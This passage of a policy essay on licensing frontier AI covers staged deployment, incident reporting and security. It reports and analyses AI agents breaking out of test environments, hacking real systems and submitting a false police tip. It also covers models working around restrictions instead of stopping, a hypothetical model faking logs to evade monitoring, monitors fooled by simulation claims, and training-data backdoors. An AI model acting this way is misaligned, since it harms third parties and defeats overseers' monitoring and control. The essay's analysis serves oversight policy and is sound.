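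A misaligned model could behave well until it had a better opportunity to misbehave. Until then, its record would look the same as an aligned model's, and that good record would be the reason for giving it more access. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse but isn't necessary for it, because the model could know that its first customers were real and still wait.

The earlier example, in which 20 of 100 models are misaligned, shows what staging can and can't do. Suppose 16 of the 20 are careless, 4 are waiting, and each stage exposes three quarters of the remaining careless ones.

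| | Models remaining | Careless | Waiting | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 100 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| After one stage | 88 | 4 | 4 | 9% |
| After two stages | 85 | 1 | 4 | 6% |

After two stages, four of the five remaining misaligned models would be waiting, compared with one in five at the start. Further stages could never reduce the misaligned share below 4 in 84, or about 5 percent.

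Many real faults are not strategic, however, and staging is good at finding them. The GPT-4o update flattered people from the start. Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview and found that the model "never attempted to be subtle" when it tried to get around restrictions, although this describes only the attempts that Anthropic detected. In the example, two stages remove 15 of the 20 misaligned models, a worthwhile reduction.

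Nobody knows how many current models, if any, would be delayed. Anthropic argued in April that its assessment would probably have detected it if Mythos Preview had been coherently misaligned, meaning that it consistently pursued hidden aims. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, has questioned whether the assessment was that reliable.

Developers can partly address the problem by simulating higher stakes before they arise. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging if Astra did not detect that the opportunity was simulated.

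A regulator could define stages by what the model is allowed to do as well as by its number of customers. A model that answers questions for a million people may have less opportunity to cause a catastrophe than one that manages a single company's servers. If each stage added only a little access, a model waiting for a chance to cause harm might act while its developer could still contain the damage. It might also keep waiting, so a good record at one level of access should count as only weak evidence of safety at a much higher one.

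### Who has to stop

Finding a fault early helps only if the developer acts on it. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. At the time, the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI later promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch too. In 2026 it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, but no law required it to. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

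A developer ordered to stop work on one model may move the work to another. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on August 7, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. According to OpenAI, increased allocation to other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. This shift may be harmless if the problem is Astra's hacking skill. But if a faulty reward in training caused the problem, the other models may share it, so an order to stop should cover every model trained in the same way.

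S.5616 would let an official prohibit a release, but gives no express power to withdraw a model already in use. It also doesn't specify whether a developer cleared to release a model to ten partners would need another review before opening it to everyone. Its definition of "deploy" covers both giving a single customer access and publishing the weights, so a developer could argue that one review was enough for both.

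A license designed for staged deployment would require a new decision before each stage and specify which findings would block the next stage. For the GPT-4o update, it might have barred OpenAI from launching until the company had investigated any warning from expert testers, no matter how much users liked the model.

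## Incident reporting

Incident reporting rules would require a developer to tell the regulator what went wrong at each stage of a model's release. The regulator needs this information to decide whether the model can move to the next stage. An incident is an event in which a model caused or seriously threatened harm. In a near miss, only luck or a late correction prevented the harm.

Incident reporting improves alignment mainly through the lessons people learn from it, so it helps later models more than the one already released. A report doesn't change a released model's weights, although the developer can respond by restricting the model or monitoring it more closely.

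### What counts as an incident

S.2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in the U.S. Senate, has the broadest definition of an incident. Its definition of "adverse AI incident" includes scheming behavior, loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, a significant erosion of healthy labor markets, and any attempt at one of these. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, this includes a chatbot that exceeds its operator's word limit.

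The definition does little harm in S.2938 because it only determines what the Energy Department would look for in its own tests, and the bill doesn't require anyone to report incidents. In a law with a reporting duty, the same definition would overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports.

The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a reporting duty and a much narrower definition. A "critical safety incident" occurs when:

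- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, a phrase the bill doesn't define; or
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

Deception counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use, which the Senate bills on release largely do not cover. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as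 a separate violation.

California's SB 53 has similar categories but gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours when there is an imminent danger to life. It is also narrower, because a loss of control or a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which borrows heavily from California's law, will set a 72-hour deadline starting in January 2027. Illinois also requires incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

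In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed revisions that would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents the developer should have known about. The second addition matters because a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to look for one.

U.S. Senator Warner's July bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of endangering life, health, property or the environment. Reports would be voluntary, and companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could submit them. The standards agency NIST would identify the causes and add suitable cases to a public database, without the names of those affected. Warner's September bill would make reports mandatory and set a deadline, according to Roll Call.

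### A deception that harms nobody

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write training code. The model skips a required safety check, then writes a false log entry to keep the monitoring program from detecting this. An engineer finds the entry ten days later and corrects it. No one outside the company has used the model, and nothing has been damaged.

An incident in which a model deceived people during real work could be the developer's most informative event of the year for alignment, but most of the proposed rules would let the developer keep it private.

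| Law or bill | Deadline | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| S.2938 | None | No, although it counts as scheming |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
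| Warner's July bill | None | No, reports are voluntary |

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. A false log entry would be reportable on that ground only if the developer's managers decided it had materially increased the chance of such a disaster. They could sincerely decide it hadn't, and would have a commercial reason to. They might still have to report it as a loss of control, depending on how the regulator interpreted the phrase. The entry would fit Trahan's category of near misses more naturally, since the engineer found the problem late but before it did any damage.

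The drafters had some reason to set a high bar. Early versions of Mythos Preview tried to hide a forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. At close to that rate, a company whose staff had 10 million interactions with a model could see almost 100 such attempts. Reporting each one separately would waste the company's time and the government's. A better rule might require a prompt report on the first case of each kind and a regular count of the rest. The FRONTIER Act would already require large developers to send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and that summary could include the count.

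### Anthropic's October disclosures

Most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to publish. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behavior by Claude models: running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind a fee or an access restriction, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

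In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. The site contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

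Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to press reports, although Anthropic's own account gives October 8. The police had not known about the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

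In other cases, Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after failing to reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis. Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee and, in a separate case, sent requests directly to the server behind a local government's property map. Some cases involved federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organizations because this could have exposed weaknesses in their systems.

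Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It described most of them as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. It thought Haiku was producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior, and said it was changing its training.

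The disclosure was fairly candid, and no regulator appears to have forced it. But Anthropic chose which cases to describe and how to characterize them. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

### Models outside their test environments

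More serious cases had come to light in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent left its test environment, gained full internet access, and broke into several outside computers over five days to reach Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to its test.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed a fourth on September 9. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. OpenAI's agent, by contrast, broke out of its environment. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records, and that Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts, then stopped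 when it identified them as real.

Google was slower to disclose a similar case. In May, its Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies during a test. Google confirmed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). Google said it had not disclosed the incident because it did not consider it misalignment. It called it "mistaken identity" and said the model had stopped each time. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google made sure the three companies knew about the incident and said they had suffered no damage.

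Google may be right about its model, but a developer's view of the cause is a poor basis for deciding what to report. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After 41 more days of work, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing, and that this was misalignment. A reporting rule should therefore depend on what happened, such as a model entering a system without permission, and the investigation can determine the cause later.

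By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research.

### What a reporting duty would have changed

Reporting deadlines would have done little to shorten most of these delays, because the companies took much longer to find the incidents than to disclose them. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's accounts, Bot Mutiny's report on the tip, and Virtualization Review (2026), which covers the July disclosure.

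| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip | July 18 | September 28, after 72 days | October 7 (to the police), after 9 days |
| Three test incidents | From April | July 24, after about three months for the earliest | July 30, after 6 days |
| Fourth test incident | January | August, after about seven months | September 9, after several weeks at most |

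A 72-hour deadline would have required the police tip to be reported to the authorities by October 1 instead of October 7, while California's 15-day deadline would not have made the report any earlier. The tip probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident under either the FRONTIER Act or SB 53, since it threatened no catastrophe and did not deceive Anthropic. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. Even if an incident did qualify, the Act would require the developer to report it to the Commerce Department but not to tell the victims.

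A duty to search for incidents would have helped more. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found no other case as severe. A large developer can therefore check its records on this scale, and a license could require it to do so every month. Trahan's "should have known" standard would have a similar effect, because a developer that never looked could not plead ignorance. But when Claude reviews Claude's transcripts, it might miss a fault that the models share.

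Google's case is the best argument for a broad duty to report. Irregular, the security firm that ran the Google test, was also Anthropic's partner in the July incidents. It said that a fictional company in its tests had a name that matched a real internet domain, and that some test environments had internet access by mistake. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Irregular was also involved in similar incidents at Meta and OpenAI. If Google had known about its incident in May and a regulator had passed on a warning, the other companies could have checked their test environments about two months before Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on July 23.

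Some of this learning happened anyway. Anthropic halted those tests within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and the timing suggests that the disclosure prompted the halt. Anthropic later built tests that recreate parts of incidents at Anthropic and other companies, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could use Anthropic's findings in the same way, because Anthropic published the full record of Mythos 5's run.

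### Aviation's near misses

Aviation is the usual model for learning from incidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

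In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up a confidential system for reporting aviation safety incidents. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing anything. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports. If several pilots describe the same confusing chart, NASA can alert whoever can correct it.

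The FRONTIER Act copies only part of aviation's reporting system. Reports would be confidential, but they would go to the department that writes the rules. State attorneys general could also ask to receive them, and could sue the developer for violating the bill's reporting section. A company lawyer would probably advise reporting as little as the law allowed. A licensing body would have the same problem, since a developer that expected near misses to count against its license would look less hard for them. The licensing body could follow aviation by requiring reports of serious incidents and having near misses reported to a separate body that cannot punish anyone.

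Railroads have a similar system for reporting close calls, which shows the limits of voluntary participation. *House members introduce rail safety bill* (2026) reports that a bill would require Amtrak and all the largest freight railroads to join the system.

Aviation also shows that incident reports can fail to prevent an accident when nobody acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial airplane came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically near the airport. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but did not recognize the danger in time.

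Congress responded with the ALERT Act, which the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) summarizes. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) has a section on notifying people of close encounters and analyzing the data.

### Why hospital reports miss most harm

Incident reporting has been less successful in hospitals. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only about 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often did not realize they should report an event. Hospitals investigated some of the reports they received but made few changes to policies or practices as a result.

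An AI developer's staff could easily make the same mistake. An engineer who sees a model get around a restriction may think of it as an ordinary bug, or even as clever, whereas a surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient knows that something has gone wrong. If developers reported incidents at the same rate as the hospitals, they would report about 14 of every 100. The regulator would also have no equivalent of the patient records that allowed the inspector general to find the incidents that the hospitals had not reported.

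The FRONTIER Act would at least require the government to read each developer's report, but that is not enough. The bill provides for an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of incidents, with the first due by January 2028. Such a summary would have come much too late to warn companies about Irregular's test environments. Warner's July bill is better on this point because NIST would have to identify causes and publish cases individually. That bill would be more useful if it required companies to submit cases.

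California has the longest record of mandatory reporting, but the state's first anonymized summary under SB 53 is not due until January 2027. The law's first year has therefore produced little public evidence about whether developers are reporting or whether officials are acting on the reports. The first summary may also show very few incidents, and a low count would reflect the law's definition of an incident as much as the models' behavior. None of Anthropic's disclosed cases clearly meets that definition, since they caused no known death or injury and the models did not hide what they had done. OpenAI's incident with more than 1,000 agents comes closer, because those agents communicated in secret.

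### Models that leave nothing to report

One objection is that reporting will miss the models people fear most. A capable model with hidden aims would try to leave no evidence, so the reports would describe only careless models. Regulators might then be reassured by a fall in reports when the models had only become better at hiding.

The events of 2026 strengthen this objection. According to Anthropic, Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four test incidents, yet Anthropic took months to notice them. Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior, but one that reviews a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The model apparently was not trying to hide its actions, and one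 that was would probably be harder to catch.

Reports from outsiders can help, because a model that deceives its developer may still leave traces on someone else's computers. Both the FRONTIER Act and Warner's July bill would allow such reports. As Anthropic notes, AISI was such an outsider when it published its account of Mythos 5's behavior on August 4. But outsiders also miss things. The Philadelphia police, for example, had the false tip for 81 days without knowing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government "may" review the public's reports but would not have to.

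Another objection is that the first serious failure could be too large to learn from. Aviation became safer partly because each crash left the rest of the industry able to investigate it and change. If a misaligned model caused a much larger disaster, there might be no comparable opportunity afterward. This is a good reason not to rely on reports of harm alone and the main argument for including near misses, the only failures that people can study before a disaster.

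Reporting near misses helps prevent a disaster only if smaller incidents precede it. A model that waits to act until it has enough power to succeed may produce none. The evidence for such precursors is better for careless misalignment. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behavior in its published assessments of earlier models. For example, Fable 5 had called price fixing unethical, then rationalized doing it in a simulated business.

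Even good reports may not lead to a repair. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the cause of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain part of the improvement, so the drop is not clear evidence that reporting made the newer models safer. Anthropic had already recorded the warning signs, but it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. It added such a test only after its models had attacked real systems.

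## Security

The other license requirements depend on the developer controlling the model it tests and releases. Security rules protect that control by keeping the model weights secret, so that nobody can copy them, and by securing the training data and code, so that nobody can tamper with what the model learns. They also limit who can change a finished model, so that customers use the version that testers examined.

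A developer can protect a model well against theft but poorly against tampering, or the reverse. Copying the weights doesn't change the original model, and a saboteur can secretly add examples to the training data without stealing anything. The Senate proposals focus on theft, but tampering is more relevant to alignment.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop, and discussions of AI security often use this scale. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

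| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of a measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
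| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weight storage cut off from outside networks |

Each security level (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 calls for two independent layers of defense, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight, because a well-funded attacker will probably know of flaws that the developer doesn't.

RAND focused on model weights because they are expensive to produce but cheap to use. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million, while RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

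RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided over SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. If a license required SL4, an inspector could check whether the developer had adopted the listed measures, but experts would still disagree about whether those measures were enough.

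### How secure developers are

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run on some systems. It also limits how fast data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit at the network level, while SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware.

Anthropic describes its own protections in similar terms. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's summary, the company designed them to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that can combine previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard. Excluding sophisticated insiders raises some doubt about the SL3 estimate, since RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insider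 threats.

A single lapse can also undo an otherwise good system. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet even SL2.

Companies' safety frameworks do little to settle the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that one framework cites RAND's security levels but does not specify the measures for reaching them. The company explained that it expected those measures to "evolve substantially". That is reasonable, but an inspector would have nothing definite to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for outside assessment of companies' security practices as well as their safety practices.

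Developers and researchers are working toward higher levels. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety framework, reports that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. IFP, a think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements.

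In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had mostly tested how much these security measures would reduce productivity and had not focused on equally strong physical security.

### What the Senate proposals ask for

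The Romney framework, which AGORA reproduces, would require developers to guard models against leaks and theft during development, before any license to release them. But the senators wrote only that developers "could be required" to report on how they followed the cybersecurity standards.

S.5616, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, is firmer. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), working with the NSA and others, would develop or choose standards to safeguard model weights "and other sensitive information". Developers would have to adopt the standards and report on them. The new office in the Commerce Department could, but need not, create ways to verify those reports. The bill sets a one-year deadline for the red-teaming standards but none for the security standards.

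Neither proposal specifies which attackers the standards should stop. CISA could choose measures equivalent to SL2 and still satisfy the text of S.5616, even though the bill's sponsors were worried about hostile states.

The Romney framework does not mention tampering. S.5616 is worded broadly enough for CISA to include it, but does not require CISA to do so. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would count both theft of a model's weights and malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents. A bill could easily cover both in its security standards, which might prevent tampering rather than only require developers to report it.

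### What theft changes

Someone who steals a model's weights can train away its safeguards and run it without monitoring. Preventing theft guards against this misuse but does not change the original model's aims.

Secrecy prevents the misalignment that could result if a thief retrained a stolen model carelessly or deliberately gave it new aims. No regulator would see the result, and the developer could not recall or repair the copy. But a license would never cover the stolen copy, so secrecy does not make the licensed model any more likely to be aligned.

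Security measures can also contain a misaligned model that tries to copy its own weights to an outside computer. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the storage system releases at most 1 megabyte per second. Copying them would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such rate limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

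A developer may need stronger security against its own model than against criminals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that the newest models may rival some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. If so, a company at SL3 might be using defenses designed for criminal gangs to contain a model with the skills of a state attacker. The model would also start inside the network, often with permission to use many of the company's systems.

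The essay proposes that companies begin by improving security for the riskiest models they use internally, to a level at least close to SL4. Some of these models have no safeguards, and others were trained to deceive people or cheat so that researchers could study the behavior. Such models would be especially useful to a thief. Before doing this, companies would need a complete inventory of their internal models, which a license could require.

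### Tampering with training

Tampering can make a model misaligned. A hostile state or a disgruntled employee could add training data that creates a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular name. The model would behave normally in any test that did not include the trigger.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that such an attack can be harder to detect than developers might expect. In one experiment, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user named Michael. A second model trained on those lists still answered in English. But when the researchers mixed in many similar lists that had no connection with German, the second model answered in German to 72 percent of the messages that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

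Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data helps the model learn the trigger, rather than diluting the poisoned data as most people would expect. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always appear together, which gives the model little basis for connecting German with the name rather than the task. The clean lists involve the same task without the name or the German influence, so the name is what distinguishes the poisoned lists.

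The effect was weaker for misalignment. A model trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of questions when the trigger was present, compared with 4.3 percent for the original model. When most of the training examples were clean, the rate reached 15.7 percent with the trigger but barely changed without it.

Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and a simple image classifier, using data they built for the purpose. They did not test the first and longest stage of training, or full retraining of larger models, so nobody knows how well such an attack would work on a frontier model.

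Even so, the study exposes a weakness in a security rule that would have developers check each new batch of data by training a small model on it and looking for bad behavior. A poisoned batch could pass that check and still create a backdoor once the developer combined it with the rest of the training data. Checking the combined data would be better, but testers could still miss a backdoor if they did not know the trigger.

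A license should control who can add training data. It could require that two people approve each addition and that the developer log the data's source in a record that no single employee can alter. An inspector can verify both without knowing anything about the model's aims. The same controls should cover the programs that grade a model's answers.

RAND's security levels do not measure protection against tampering, because RAND studied only theft and left out the poisoning of training data. Many of its measures would also keep out an intruder who wanted to tamper. However, a license that required only "SL4" could fail to protect against employees who can edit the training data but have no access to the weights.

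Protecting training from tampering does not prevent accidental faults. No published account suggests that sabotage caused GPT-4o's flattery or Mythos 5's attacks on real systems. If most misalignment comes from developers' own mistakes, even perfect protection against tampering would prevent only a small part of it.

An AI model that helps to build its successor could also sabotage it. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of manipulation by insiders, attackers or AI models. A license could also forbid models to change their successors' training without a person's approval. This would probably do more for alignment than any other security rule, provided that the person understands the change and has time to examine it.

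### Checking which model is running

A test result applies only to the weights that testers examined. If someone alters the weights afterward, or the developer quietly substitutes another version, the license no longer describes the model that customers use.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began attaching digital signatures to its internal model traffic, which exposed one very rare and harmless fault. A regulator could use a mature version of this system to record which weights passed its tests and require the developer to show that it was still running them. An update would then prompt a decision about whether to repeat the tests. The check would stop a developer from presenting old test results as if they applied to a new model, but it would not reveal whether the approved weights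 were aligned.

### Whether security buys time

Security could help alignment indirectly by making it easier for a leading developer to slow down. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its closest rival when it discovers that its newest model deceives people. If it stops for three months to find the cause, it will still be three months ahead. But if the rival steals the weights on the first day, the lead disappears, and the rival may continue without fixing the fault. A developer that fears theft therefore has less reason to stop.

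The main objection is that rivals can catch up without stealing weights, through their own research and by learning a competitor's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these methods. Unlike weights, the methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a company cannot secure them in one place.

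Rivals can also train their own models on a better model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Developers can make this harder, for example by hiding a model's detailed reasoning, but Anthropic expects that blocking such copying will make stealing the weights more attractive.

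Strong security also slows the developer that adopts it. RAND warns that SL4 requires much greater sacrifices in productivity and convenience than the lower levels. A license could impose the same burden on every US developer, but not on foreign rivals.

The argument is convincing for short pauses, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face breach. It is much weaker for a year-long pause, because security can protect a six-month lead but not lengthen it. The developer would also have to spend the time on alignment, which a security standard would not require.

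### Giving testers secure access

The more people who have access to a model, the more people a thief can bribe or impersonate. Some of RAND's experts thought a company could not secure its weights unless it limited authorized access to a few dozen people at most. Two or three outside testing teams could make up much of that number.

Developers have good reason to worry about outsiders. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to access several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody took any weights.

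But a security rule that denied all outside testers access to a model's weights and training data could make a license worse for alignment. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise, the only team that missed the model's hidden objective was the one without that access. Such a rule would also give a developer a respectable excuse for refusing an audit it expected to fail.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) say that developers already restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves testers without information they need. Their project, which Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It compares six kinds of access, from asking a model questions to handling its training data, against seven risks, including theft, tampering and access that continues after the work ends. For each risk,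 it assigns safeguards to the developer, the tester or both.

Under this approach, testers get only the access their task requires, and only for a fixed time. A team checking whether a model refuses to write malware may need only a chat window. An alignment audit may require the team to study the model's internal activity, but the team can do that without taking a copy of the weights.

In an audit, the testers could write a program to analyze the model and submit it to the developer's secure network, where it would run next to the weights. They would receive the results through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. The system would log each request, and the testers' access would expire when the audit ends. RAND already recommends restricted interfaces of this kind for a company's own staff at SL3.

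RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted even while a program is using it. The technology was not ready for this use in mid-2024, but it might eventually hide the model's weights from testers and a regulator's secret tests from the developer.

These arrangements make audits slower. A model's internal activity produces far more data than its written answers do, so under strict limits on what leaves the network, testers would have to do nearly all their analysis inside the network. A regulator that required such limits should allow more time than the 21 days in Warner's July bill.

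Another option is for outside evaluators to work inside the company. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outsiders usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

If the Energy Department used S.2938 to collect the weights of every frontier model, it would become the main target for anyone trying to steal them. Government testers could instead work inside the companies that develop the models.

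A license could settle most disputes over access by requiring a developer that refuses a form of access on security grounds to offer a secure alternative that lets testers do the same work. If the developer and the testers disagreed about whether the alternative was good enough, the regulator would decide.
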